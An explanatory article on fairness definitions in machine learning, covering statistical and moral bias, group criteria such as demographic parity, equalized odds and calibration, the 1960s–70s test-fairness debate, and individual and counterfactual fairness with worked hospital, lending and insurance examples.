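# Fairness definitions in machine learning and whether an AI system can be verified as free of bias

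## What does it mean to say that a machine-learning model is biased?

Fairness in machine learning is a field of research on how predictive models treat different groups of people and how to define, measure and reduce unjustified differences in that treatment. A machine-learning model is a rule that a computer derives from past cases and applies to new ones. Banks use such models to predict who will repay a loan, courts to predict who will miss a hearing or commit a crime if released before trial, and hospitals to estimate who has a disease. The research mostly concerns protected groups, which are defined by characteristics such as race, sex, age or disability. Unequal treatment based on these characteristics is legally or morally suspect.

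Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) point out in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* that specialists in educational testing have argued over similar questions since the 1960s. The present literature began to grow quickly in 2016 with a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that many US courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black people high-risk far more often than white people. In the tool's defence, a given score corresponded to the same chance of reoffending in both groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* credits this dispute with setting the terms of most later debate, including the widespread assumption that a formula can settle whether a model is fair.

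### From a record to a decision

A model starts from a record, meaning the facts available about one person, such as age, blood pressure and earlier diagnoses. Its developers train it on the records of past patients whose outcomes they know, using a procedure that fits patterns connecting records to outcomes. The trained model usually produces a *risk score*, a number that estimates the person's chance of having the outcome. *Classification*, a chapter of the fairness textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, illustrates the idea with diabetes. If the record holds only height and weight, the ideal score for someone who is 1.76 metres tall and weighs 68 kilograms is the share of all people with those measurements who have diabetes. In symbols, r(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x), where X is the record and Y equals 1 for people with the outcome and 0 for everyone else. Real datasets never contain enough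 people to cover every possible record, so a trained model only approximates this ideal.

Somebody then has to choose a *threshold*, the score at or above which the model flags a person for action. The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose a false alarm does harm a, a missed case does harm m, and correct calls do no harm. Flagging a person with score r does an average harm of (1 − r)a, and not flagging them does an average harm of rm, so flagging does less harm when r is above a/(a + m). The threshold is therefore one half if the two mistakes are equally harmful, and one tenth if a missed case is nine times as harmful as a false alarm. How harmful one mistake is relative to the other is a judgement that cannot be derived from the data.

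It is hard to call a score wrong about one person, so its quality shows only across many people. A phone that recognises its owner's face is either right or wrong each time, but a score of 0.7 for reoffending is accurate if seven in ten of the people who receive it reoffend, whatever any one of them does. Most accounts of fairness also compare groups, because they hold that like cases deserve like treatment. A minority view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also covers, is that a model can be unfair just by being inaccurate or obscure, even if it is equally so for everybody.

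### Error and injustice

In statistics, bias is systematic error that makes an estimate differ, on average, from the true value. In the *Introduction* to their textbook, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan give the example of a retailer whose predicted delivery times are consistently a few hours too early. The error in this example does not involve any social group, and there are well-established methods for finding and correcting such errors.

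In public debate, "bias" usually means an unjustified disadvantage to a group. Under an early version of this definition, which Friedman and Nissenbaum offered in 1996 and *Bias does not equal bias* quotes, a computer system is biased if it systematically and unfairly denies people some good "on grounds that are unreasonable or inappropriate". Applying that definition depends mostly on judging what is "unreasonable", which no dataset records. Standards bodies have preferred more neutral definitions. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Terms and definitions* adopts the wording of ISO, the international standards organisation, under which bias is a systematic difference in the treatment of some people or things compared with others. Taken literally, that includes a model that flags sick people and clears healthy ones. Birhane (2026), in *Algorithmic Bias*, instead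 counts unjust, inaccurate and otherwise disparate results all as bias, while noting that the field has no agreed definition of fairness.

Statistical error and injustice can each occur without the other. A model that adds two percentage points to every patient's estimated risk is statistically biased, but if the hospital raises its threshold by the same two points, every patient gets the same decision as they would have without the error. Developers might even introduce statistical bias deliberately to make a model morally unbiased. *Algorithmic bias in autonomous systems* (Danks and London, 2017) gives the hypothetical example of a model for allocating healthcare whose developers train it on data that reflect the distribution they think is right, because the existing one is unjust.

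The reverse case is more troubling because accuracy does not prevent it. Mitchell and colleagues argue that even if crime could be measured perfectly, without statistical bias, crime rates would still reflect objectionable social structures, including decisions about what to define as a crime. Fazelpour and Danks (2021), in *Algorithmic bias*, make a similar point about a university where racism holds some students back. A model trained on its records will correctly predict that these students are less likely to succeed. The university passes the injustice on if it uses the predictions to decide whom to admit, but may reduce it by using them to decide whom to help. Fazelpour and Danks suspect that most defenders of COMPAS who call it unbiased are talking about statistical bias, while most critics are talking about moral bias, in which case both may be right.

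A *disparity*, by contrast, is a measured difference between groups, and it may or may not be a bias in either sense. In 2016, white residents of many US cities were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live in a neighbourhood where Amazon offered free same-day delivery. Amazon said it had chosen areas based on cost and efficiency, and that race was not an explicit factor. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan note that a system that favoured postcodes ending in an odd digit would not have caused a similar outcry. The racial gap looks objectionable because of the history of segregation, which the delivery data do not include.

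Danks and London conclude that anyone who alleges bias has to say which standard the system departs from. Anyone who denies bias should also have to say which standard they are using.

### Where bias enters

*A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) describes two hypothetical engineers. The first finds that her smile detector misses more smiles on women than on men. She adds pictures of women until the training data has as many women as men, and the detector improves. Her colleague tries the same fix on a hiring model that rates few women as suitable, but it doesn't help. The fix worked for the smile detector because its training data had included too few women. The hiring model was trained on ratings that people had given to past candidates, and if those people underrated women, more ratings from the same source would carry the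 same bias.

*Label bias* is an error in the recorded outcome that differs between groups. It can arise when courts use re-arrest as the record of reoffending, because police may be more likely to arrest members of one group for the same conduct. A model can then predict re-arrest very well but reoffending badly.

The first engineer's problem was *selection bias*, a mismatch between the people in the data and the people on whom the model will be used. ImageNet, a widely used collection of 1.2 million labelled pictures, drew about 45% of its images from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. Suresh and Guttag cite evidence that a model trained on it did worse on some kinds of picture from India and Pakistan. Sometimes the data excludes people by design. A lender, for example, learns who repays only from the applicants it accepted. Even a representative sample can leave a model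 unreliable for a group that makes up 5% of the population, because the sample contains few of its members.

Before any data are collected, someone chooses the target, which is the outcome the model will predict. "Student success" might mean first-year grades, second-year grades or salary after graduation. Fazelpour and Danks suppose that minority students face extra difficulties in their first year. If so, using first-year grades as the target will put them at a disadvantage that using second-year grades would not. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan consider this choice especially critical because a flaw in the target is certain to distort the predictions, while a flaw in another variable need not.

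Choices made during training can also bias a model. If a disease progresses differently in women and men, for example, a single model may predict it poorly for both. Developers who tune a model for overall accuracy can overlook a small group whose errors barely change the average. Deleting race from the data seldom helps, because home addresses and other entries contain much of the same information.

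Finally, bias can come from where and how people use a model. A model built at a research hospital may fail at a rural clinic with different patients and fewer resources. A doctor or a judge may also read more into a score than its developers intended, or act on it for one group and ignore it for another.

### Two groups of patients

Suppose a hospital uses a model to screen for a disease in two groups of 1,000 patients each. The *base rate*, the share of a group that has the outcome (here, the disease), is 30% in group A and 10% in group B. A confusion table divides each group's patients into four cells, according to whether the model flagged them and whether they have the disease.

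| Group A | Has the disease | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 240 | 70 | 310 |
| Not flagged | 60 | 630 | 690 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

| Group B | Has the disease | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The first column gives the *true positive rate*, the share of people with the disease whom the model flags. It is 80% in both groups (240 out of 300 in group A and 80 out of 100 in group B). The second column gives the *false positive rate*, the share of people without the disease whom the model flags. It is 10% in both groups (70 out of 700 in group A and 90 out of 900 in group B). By these two measures, the model treats the groups identically.

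The groups look different when the table is read along the rows. The share flagged is the true positive rate times the base rate, plus the false positive rate times the share without the disease. That is 31% in group A (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) and 17% in group B (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9). The *positive predictive value*, the share of flagged people who have the disease, is 77% in group A (240 of 310) and 47% in group B (80 of 170). A flagged patient therefore probably has the disease in group A but is more likely to be healthy in group B.

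A patient with the disease might call this model fair because it catches four in five sick people in each group. A healthy patient in group B who has just had an unpleasant follow-up test might disagree, because the hospital tests 90 healthy people in that group to find 80 sick ones, compared with 70 to find 240 in group A. If a flag brings something people want, such as one of the few places in a care programme, some might complain that group A gets nearly twice as many flags as group B, and others might reply that group A has three times as many sick people.

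All of this assumes that the first column is accurate. Suppose that doctors have failed to diagnose another 100 patients in group B, whom the tables count as healthy, and that the model flags 10 of them, the same proportion as among the other patients recorded as healthy. Then 200 people in group B have the disease and the model has found 90 of them, so its true positive rate is 45%, although the rate calculated from the hospital's records would still be 80%.

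### Measuring, auditing, proving and certifying

In ordinary speech, "checking" whether a model like this one is biased can mean doing any of four different things.

Measuring a disparity means computing a rate for each group and comparing the results. The gap of 30 percentage points in positive predictive value is one such measurement. Before concluding from it that a model is biased, someone has to say how large a gap is acceptable and why this rate is the right one to compare.

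An *audit* checks a model against a criterion. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard for this vocabulary, defines an audit as gathering relevant information and evaluating it objectively to determine how far an object fulfils "specified requirements", which the auditor must have before starting. An auditor who requires true positive rates within five percentage points of each other will pass the hospital's model. Another, who requires the same of positive predictive values, will fail it on the same 2,000 patients. People use the word loosely. In the UK, the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *The need for effective AI assurance* (2021) criticises its use for both reviews of whether a company follows the rules and tests that feed inputs to a system and observe the outputs. In the US, NTIA's *Glossary of Terms* (2024) reserves it for independent evaluations,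 although a company can also check its own model against a stated criterion.

*Proving* a property means showing mathematically that a system satisfies some requirement. DSIT's *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques*, a UK government guide, lists this as formal verification. Unlike a test, which covers only the cases somebody tried, a proof covers every case within its assumptions. For instance, one might prove that changing only the entry for group in a patient's record never changes the score. The proof is trivial for a model that does not read that entry, but such a model could still have produced both of the tables above, so the proof would not settle the dispute about them.

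To *certify* a model is to issue a statement, based on an audit or a proof, that it meets a stated criterion. The standard defines the issuer as a third party, and IAF's *What is certification?* (2021) repeats that definition. A certificate adds only the issuer's name to the existing evidence. Electropedia's *attestation* (2013), an entry in an international technical dictionary, notes that such a statement does not by itself give contractual or other legal guarantees.

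An audit, a proof or a certificate needs a stated requirement, and a measurement needs at least a choice of what to measure. The claim "this system has no bias" does not specify a group, a rate, a population or a standard of justification. Can an audit, a proof, a certificate or a measurement support that claim, and if not, what narrower claim could any of these methods support?

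## How do definitions based on group statistics work?

Most fairness criteria for machine-learning models require some rate, such as the share of people flagged or the true positive rate, to be the same in every protected group. Researchers have proposed more than two dozen criteria, and the main ones that compare group rates fall into three families: *independence*, *separation* and *sufficiency*. Several of the criteria date from a debate over school and employment tests half a century ago.

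### Fair tests, 1966 to 1976

The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination by larger employers and by universities that receive federal money, and people soon asked whether standardised tests broke the new law. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces the research that followed. The researchers who studied these tests faced much the same problem as the developers of a risk score, because a test score also predicts a later outcome (grades or job performance) and somebody has to choose a cutoff.

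Anne Cleary gave the first formal definition in 1966. She called a test biased if a single formula for predicting performance from scores gives predictions that are consistently too high or too low for some group. She compared SAT scores with college grades at three institutions and found little evidence of such bias. Larger studies later found that the SAT predicted higher grades for Black students than they earned.

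Robert Thorndike argued in 1971 that fairness depends on how an institution uses a test. He wanted selection rates to be proportional to success rates. If 50% of one group and 80% of another would succeed, their selection rates should be in the ratio 50 to 80. The same year, Richard Darlington proved that Cleary's and Thorndike's rules conflict unless the test predicts perfectly or the outcome is uncorrelated with group. In *Bias in Selection* (1973), Cole proposed that people who would succeed should have the same chance of selection regardless of group.

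Cole also calculated how much the choice of rule matters. In one of her examples, 100 minority and 400 majority applicants compete for 100 places. About 31% of the minority applicants and 50% of the majority applicants would succeed, and a given test score predicts the same performance in both groups.

| Rule | Minority applicants selected | Majority applicants selected |
|---|---|---|
| Cleary: take the highest predicted performance | 4.5% | 23.9% |
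| Thorndike: match selection rates to success rates | 13.3% | 21.6% |
| Cole: equal chances for those who would succeed | 16.4% | 20.9% |
| Darlington: highest predicted performance, with a bonus for minority applicants | 20.0% | 20.0% |

On the same test results, Cleary's rule admits four or five minority applicants and Darlington's admits twenty. *The New Definitions of Test Fairness in Selection* (Flaugher, 1973) presented these four rules as distinct models of fair selection.

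In 1976 Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick considered two further conditions, the yes-or-no versions of what researchers now call separation and sufficiency. They endorsed neither, and argued that institutions should instead weigh the social benefits and costs of each selection policy. Work on formal definitions then largely stopped. In 2001 Cole and Michael Zieky wrote that this work had produced no generally agreed method for deciding whether a test is fair.

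### Independence

Let R be a person's score, G their group, Y their outcome as before, and D the decision, which is 1 if the model flags them and 0 if it does not. The symbol ⊥ means two quantities are statistically independent, so knowing one does not help you guess the other.

Independence is the condition R ⊥ G, under which scores have the same distribution in every group. For yes-or-no decisions it becomes *demographic parity*:

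P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B)

This definition requires the model to flag every group at the same rate. The hospital's model fails because it flags 31% of group A and 17% of group B. Some researchers use a looser version, which they link to an "80% rule" in US discrimination law. It requires the lower rate divided by the higher rate to be at least 0.8. The hospital's ratio is 0.55, so its model fails this version too.

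The moral idea is that all groups have an equal claim to whatever the model distributes. The US Employment Service applied a similar idea in 1981, when it began ranking each job applicant only against members of the same ethnic group. Ranking applicants this way gives every group the same distribution of percentile ranks. Critics attacked the practice, known as race-norming, and Congress banned it in 1991.

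Demographic parity rules out a perfect model whenever base rates differ. If 30% of group A and 10% of group B are sick, a model that flagged exactly the sick patients would violate the criterion because it would flag the groups at different rates. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, count this as a serious flaw, since it is hard to call a prediction discriminatory when it matches what happens. For the same reason, medical researchers seldom use the criterion. Gao, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *What is Fair?*, give the example of multiple sclerosis, which is more common in women than in men. Gao and colleagues do see a use for demographic parity in checking whether a model puts some groups in the high-risk category more often than others. One study of heart-failure patients did this and found gaps between ethnic groups, particularly in models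 that lacked data on patients' social circumstances.

A bad model can also pass. Suppose the hospital has plenty of data on group A and almost none on group B. Its model flags exactly the 300 sick patients in group A, and 300 patients in group B at random. Both groups have a flag rate of 30%, but in group B the model flags, on average, only 30 of the 100 sick patients, along with 270 healthy people. Hardt and colleagues point out that this can happen unintentionally, just because one group has little training data.

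### Separation

Separation is the condition R ⊥ G | Y, where the bar means "given". Among people with the same outcome, scores do not depend on group. For yes-or-no decisions, Hardt and colleagues named the condition *equalized odds*:

P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 1 and y = 0

This condition equates true positive rates when y = 1 and false positive rates when y = 0. *Equal opportunity* is weaker. It requires only equal true positive rates, and is the same as Cole's 1973 rule. The hospital's model satisfies both conditions, with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 10% in each group. A perfect model would also satisfy both, whatever the base rates.

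The moral idea here is that people with the same outcome have an equal claim to be classified correctly. If two patients both have a disease, the chance that the hospital finds it should not depend on their group. Which error rate matters most depends on whether being flagged helps or harms the person. Hardt and colleagues had desirable decisions in mind, such as a loan for someone who would repay it. When a flag is a burden, as it is for a defendant, the false positive rate may matter more. Sometimes both error rates matter. Gao and colleagues describe a team that chose equalized odds to assess COVID-19 screening tools because missed cases would leave some groups without adequate monitoring and false alarms would give others unnecessary tests.

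Cole and Hardt's team also argue that the institution should bear the burden of poor prediction. If a test predicts badly for one group, few of its members get a high predicted performance, so an institution that accepts the people with the highest predictions will reject most of those in the group who would have succeeded. Equal opportunity forces the institution to lower its cutoff for that group and accept more people who will fail. The burden then falls on the institution, which can reduce it by finding a better test.

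Hardt and colleagues estimated that cost using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. They counted people as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account over the next 18 to 24 months, and imagined a lender who breaks even on applicants with an 82% chance of not defaulting. They found the most profitable lending policy under each of several rules.

| Rule | What must be equal across four racial groups | Share of maximum profit |
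|---|---|---|
| No constraint | Nothing | 100% |
| Race-blind | The score cutoff | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | The share of non-defaulters who get loans | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | The shares of non-defaulters and of defaulters who get loans | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | The share of all applicants who get loans | 69.8% |

Under the race-blind rule, Black applicants who would not have defaulted found it much harder to get a loan than other non-defaulters. Equal opportunity removes that gap with a separate cutoff for each group. Equalized odds is harder to achieve, because the scores predict default better for white people than for the other groups. The lender needs two cutoffs per group, must decide at random for applicants who score between them, and ends up classifying everybody as poorly as it classifies the group that is hardest to predict.

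That feature lets a model satisfy equalized odds by getting worse. Suppose the hospital's original model had found 270 of the 300 sick patients in group A, with only 35 false alarms, and had treated group B as in the earlier table. The hospital could equalise the rates by randomly cancelling two in every 17 of group A's flags and randomly flagging one in every 17 of the group's other patients. On average, it would then find 240 sick patients and raise 70 false alarms, matching the table's figures for group A. Thirty more sick people would go undetected, 35 more healthy people would get a needless follow-up test, and nobody in group B would be better off. Hardt and colleagues recommend this kind of adjustment only when better data and inputs are no longer an option.

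### Sufficiency

Sufficiency is the condition Y ⊥ G | R, which swaps the places of score and outcome. Among people with the same score, the outcome does not depend on group. Applied to yes-or-no decisions, it requires flagged people to have the same chance of the outcome in every group, and unflagged people likewise. *Predictive parity* is the first half alone, and equates positive predictive values:

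P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = B)

The hospital's model fails, since 77% of flagged patients in group A have the disease and 47% in group B.

*Calibration within groups* applies to the score itself and requires that P(Y = 1 | R = r, G = g) = r for every score r and group g. For example, 40% of the patients in each group who score 0.4 must have the disease. This is slightly stronger than sufficiency. If 40% of the people in each group who score 0.6 were sick, the score would satisfy sufficiency but not calibration, and the developers could fix that by relabelling 0.6 as 0.4.

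Calibration reflects the moral idea that people with equal risks deserve equal treatment. Robert Guion, who studied employment tests, wrote in 1966 that unfair discrimination occurs when people with equal chances of success on a job have unequal chances of being hired. A doctor can also read a calibrated score the same way for every patient, regardless of group.

The hospital's tables record flags but not scores, so they do not show whether its score is calibrated. The following hypothetical score is calibrated, and it would produce both tables if the hospital flagged everyone who scored 0.4 or more.

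| Score | Group A: patients | Group A: sick | Group B: patients | Group B: sick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 290 | 232 | 30 | 24 |
| 0.4 | 20 | 8 | 140 | 56 |
| 0.1 | 600 | 60 | 200 | 20 |
| 0 | 90 | 0 | 630 | 0 |

In both groups, the proportion of sick patients in every row equals the score. The flags still violate predictive parity, because most flagged patients in group A score 0.8 and most in group B score 0.4. Showing that a model is calibrated therefore does not show that its flags are equally reliable in each group. The flags in this example also satisfy equalized odds, which is possible only because calibration applies to the score and equalized odds applies to the flags. When base rates differ, no imperfect score can satisfy both separation and sufficiency.

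A poor model can easily satisfy calibration. The hospital could give every patient in group A a score of 0.3 and every patient in group B a score of 0.1. Both scores would be perfectly calibrated, but they wouldn't distinguish between patients within a group. With a threshold of 0.2, the hospital would flag everyone in group A, including 700 healthy people, and nobody in group B, where 100 people are sick.

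The same trick can work on a smaller scale, where it is harder to notice. Suppose the hospital uses the score in the table but raises its threshold to 0.5, so that it flags 290 patients in group A and 30 in group B. A developer then stops using the information that separates the patients in group B who score 0.8 from those who score 0.4, and gives all 170 of them their average score, 0.47. The score is still calibrated, but the hospital no longer flags anyone in group B, and so misses 24 sick patients it flagged before. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) explains that calibration cannot rule this out because it depends only on the score and the outcome, so differences between people that the score leaves out do not affect it.

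A model trained only for accuracy tends to be approximately calibrated, as long as its inputs reveal group membership. Hardt and colleagues therefore regard sufficiency as a sign that a score makes full use of group membership to predict the outcome, not as a protection against discrimination.

### What data the definitions need

An auditor can check demographic parity using only each person's group and the model's decision about them. The auditor can run this check on the day the model goes into use, and errors in recorded outcomes cannot affect the result.

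Every other definition also needs outcomes, some of which are easier to get than others. Predictive parity requires them only for flagged people. If the hospital gives each flagged patient a follow-up test, it will learn that 80 of the 170 flagged patients in group B have the disease. The true positive rate also depends on the 20 sick patients the model missed, and the hospital will not know about them unless they develop symptoms later or it tests a sample of the unflagged patients. Calibration requires outcomes at every score, including the lowest. Thorndike complained in 1971 that the debate on test fairness assumed a perfectly relevant, reliable and unbiased measure of success. Hardt and colleagues say that equalized odds requires such a measure too, and warn that the recorded outcome may be biased.

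All the definitions require data on group membership, which institutions often don't record. Cleary worked out the race of the students in her study from an admissions office, a list of Black students kept by the NAACP (a civil rights organisation) and class photographs. Guion wrote in 1966 that clear criteria for sorting people into racial categories are hard to find.

### Leaving the characteristic out

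A simpler proposal is to delete the protected characteristic from the model's inputs, which Hardt and colleagues call "fairness through unawareness". They reject it because of *redundant encodings*, which are other entries that reveal the same information. No single entry has to reveal much. Suppose a record contains yes-or-no entries that are each "yes" for 55% of group A and 45% of group B, and are otherwise unrelated. If the groups are the same size, guessing a person's group from one entry is right 55% of the time. Guessing from the majority of 101 entries is right about 84% of the time, and from the majority of 401 entries about 98%. A model trained on such records can use group membership almost as well as if it were one of the inputs.

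Deleting the characteristic from the data would not guarantee any of the three conditions, even if no other data revealed it. A model that reads only a blood test will usually flag a larger share of the group where the disease is more common, which violates independence. If the test detects the disease less reliably in group B, the model will miss a larger share of that group's sick patients, which violates separation. Sufficiency can fail because the characteristic is missing. Suppose equal numbers of patients in groups A and B get a certain test result, and 40% of those in group A and 20% of those in group B have the disease. A model that cannot tell the groups apart will give all these patients a score of 0.3, which is too low for group A and too high for group B.

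Deleting race from the data can also prevent a remedy. In the lending example, the cutoffs that produce equal opportunity differ by race, so the lender has to know each applicant's race to apply them.

Group statistics cannot show whether a model uses a stand-in for the missing characteristic. Hardt and colleagues describe two lenders. One improves its predictions by adding the language an applicant speaks at home, which reveals the applicant's group and has no other bearing on repayment. The other uses only income, which differs between the groups and directly affects whether people can repay. Only the first lender seems to be profiling its applicants. Hardt and colleagues chose numbers for which the scores, groups and outcomes have the same joint distribution in both cases. Both scores satisfy sufficiency and violate independence and separation, and no other statistic computed from those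 three quantities can distinguish the lenders. To distinguish them, an investigator has to know what the inputs mean and how they come to be related to repayment.

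## How do definitions based on individuals, causes and many groups work?

A group's flag rate does not show which of its members were flagged, so a hospital could satisfy demographic parity by flagging sick patients in one group and random patients in another. Some definitions try to prevent this by comparing pairs of people. Others compare a person with a hypothetical version of that person in another group, and still others apply group statistics to very many overlapping subgroups. All of them require something the hospital's tables do not contain, such as a measure of similarity or a theory of what causes what.

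### Individual fairness

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, proposed that a model should treat similar people similarly. They let the model decide partly at random, so that M(x) is the probability that it flags person x. A *similarity metric*, d(x, y), gives the difference between two people for the purpose of the decision, from 0 (no relevant difference) to 1 (completely different). For yes-or-no decisions, the model is individually fair if every pair of people satisfies

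|M(x) − M(y)| ≤ d(x, y)

Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. It limits how much the output can change when the person changes a little.

For example, suppose two 60-year-old patients have the same symptoms and blood pressure. One has three earlier diagnoses on record, while the other lives far from a clinic and has none. The model flags the first with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.3, a difference of 0.6. The model violates the condition if the metric compares symptoms and puts the patients 0.1 apart, but satisfies it if the metric compares recorded diagnoses and puts them 0.7 apart. The patients and the model are the same in both cases, so the choice of metric determines the result.

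The condition also rules out most ordinary thresholds. A hospital that flags everyone who scores 0.4 or more will always flag a patient who scores 0.41 and never flag one who scores 0.39. To treat these two patients similarly, the hospital would have to decide at random near the threshold, for instance by letting the chance of a flag rise steadily from 0 at a score of 0.3 to 1 at a score of 0.5. A model can also satisfy the condition by giving everyone the same chance of a flag, so Dwork and colleagues look for the least harmful model that satisfies it. A computer can find this model with a standard method called linear programming.

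Dwork and colleagues proved that individual fairness guarantees demographic parity only when the similarity metric places the two groups close together overall. If most of group A is far from most of group B, a model can treat similar people alike and still flag the groups at very different rates.

Dwork and colleagues suggest that a regulator might impose the metric or a civil rights organisation might propose it, and that it should be public and open to revision. They concede that obtaining it is one of the hardest parts of their approach. Even with a metric, an auditor cannot confirm from a sample that the condition holds, because it covers every pair of people in the population and a violation may involve people outside the sample. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) therefore proposes a weaker condition that developers can prove from samples.

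Recent work makes the metric easier to obtain. In *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026) infer it from answers to questions such as "is this patient more similar to that one or to the other?", which people may find easier than giving a number. They proved that their algorithm converges quickly on the true metric, assuming that such a metric exists, that it has a particular mathematical form and that the answers reflect it. In their experiments, a model that was fair by the estimated metric was about as fair by the true one. If the people who answer share a prejudice about which patients are alike, however, the algorithm will reproduce it. *FairExpand* (2025) deals with networks of people in which similarity is known for only some pairs.

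### Counterfactual fairness

*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) defines a decision as fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. The paper uses a *causal model* to work out what would have happened, which combines a diagram of arrows from causes to effects with an equation for each effect. The model also includes background variables, written U, for unrecorded facts about a person that nothing else in the diagram causes.

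One of their examples is a car insurer. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also tend to like red cars. People in group A like red cars more than people in group B do, but are no more aggressive and have no more accidents. The diagram is therefore:

group → red cars ← aggressiveness → accidents

To put numbers on this, suppose that the number of red cars a driver has owned equals their aggressiveness, on a scale from 0 to 5, plus one if they are in group A. Consider a driver in group A who has owned three. The calculation has three steps:

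1. Infer the background variables from the actual record. This driver's aggressiveness must be 2.
2. Change the characteristic. Put the driver in group B and leave aggressiveness at 2.
3. Recompute everything that depends on the characteristic. The driver would have owned two red cars.

An insurer that charges $100 per red car would charge this driver $300 in reality and $200 in the hypothetical case, so its pricing is unfair. The insurer could make the price $200 in both cases by subtracting one car for drivers in group A before multiplying. Like the lender's separate cutoffs, that correction requires knowing each person's group.

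In most causal models the record does not determine the background variables exactly, and the definition compares probabilities. For a person in group A with record x, it requires

P(R₍G←A₎ = r | X = x, G = A) = P(R₍G←B₎ = r | X = x, G = A)

for every score r, where R₍G←B₎ is the score the person would have had in group B. Both sides describe the same person, with the same actual record.

Kusner and colleagues tried this on data about 21,790 students at 163 US law schools. They assumed race, sex and an unrecorded quantity they called knowledge affect a student's earlier grades, entrance-test score and first-year law grades. A model that predicted first-year grades from all the recorded data had a typical error of 0.873. Removing race and sex raised the error to 0.894, and a model that used only each student's inferred knowledge had an error of 0.929. If the assumed diagram is right, the third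 model is counterfactually fair, and the other two would have given many students different predictions had their race been different.

In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, Rosenblatt (2022) argued that counterfactual fairness adds little to demographic parity. Rosenblatt showed that a counterfactually fair algorithm also satisfies demographic parity, and that a trivial modification makes any algorithm with demographic parity counterfactually fair. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) disputes the equivalence. The need for a modification matters to an auditor because an unmodified model can satisfy demographic parity without being counterfactually fair. For example, suppose patients in both groups have a background number spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a model flags the lowest 30% in group A and the highest 30% in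 group B. The flag rates are equal, but no flagged patient would have been flagged in the other group with the same background number.

### Fair and unfair paths

Like demographic parity, counterfactual fairness can rule out a perfect prediction. Kusner and colleagues accept that, under their definition, even a perfect forecast of loan default is unfair if prejudiced employers turn people down because of their race and some of those people then default. The same rule can be too strict in medicine because, as *SPARC* (2024) points out, some diseases occur mainly in one sex.

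In *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, Chiappa (2018) therefore separates the paths in the diagram into fair and unfair. A decision is fair if it would have been the same had the characteristic been different along the unfair paths only. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) explains how to compute this by going through the variables in causal order, passing on the changed value along the chosen paths and the actual value along all others. Choosing every path gives ordinary counterfactual fairness.

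Suppose sex affects a hormone that contributes to a disease, and also affects how readily doctors order scans. A woman has a hormone level of 5 and has had one scan. According to the causal model, as a man she would have had a level of 3 and two scans. Ordinary counterfactual fairness compares her actual score with the score for a level of 3 and two scans. If the hormone path is fair and the scan path is unfair, the right comparison is with the score for a level of 5 and two scans.

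Graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s are the standard example. *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) reports that the university accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, a gap that arose because women applied more often to competitive departments and that vanished within departments. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, treats the causal path from sex to admission through choice of department as fair. Someone who thinks universities or schools steer women away from certain subjects could call it unfair, and the admissions data cannot settle that disagreement.

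Data also cannot determine which causal model is right. Kusner and colleagues note that infinitely many sets of equations fit the same observations, even observations from experiments on every variable. *Causal Graph Neural Networks for Healthcare* (Mesinovic, Buhlan and Zhu, 2025) cites a general theorem that statistical associations cannot establish what would have happened to a person without added causal assumptions.

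Two recent methods rely on weaker assumptions. Valério and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, test a model against all the causal diagrams that fit both the data and experts' knowledge, and report how much the result varies. They still assume that no relevant variable is missing. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) calculates a range for the amount of unfairness instead of a single value. It notes that data usually don't determine counterfactual probabilities even if the diagram is correct, and that the range is likely to widen as the assumptions get weaker. An auditor can report such a range honestly, but a range that includes both zero and a large value does little to show whether the model is fair.

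### What a swap test measures

A *counterfactual swap test* runs a model on two versions of a record that differ only in a stated characteristic, and compares the outputs. It needs no causal model, which makes it easy to run and popular. But it skips the third step of Kusner and colleagues' calculation, so anything else in the record that the characteristic has influenced stays unchanged.

The insurer example shows how a swap test can go wrong. If a tester changes the driver's group but leaves the three red cars in the record, the unfair pricing still charges $100 per car, or $300, and passes. The corrected pricing fails, although it is fair, because it rises from $200 to $300. A driver in group B with three red cars has an aggressiveness of 3, so the altered record describes a different driver. A swap test can show whether a model uses the entry that the tester changed, but not whether the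 model would have treated the person the same way in another group.

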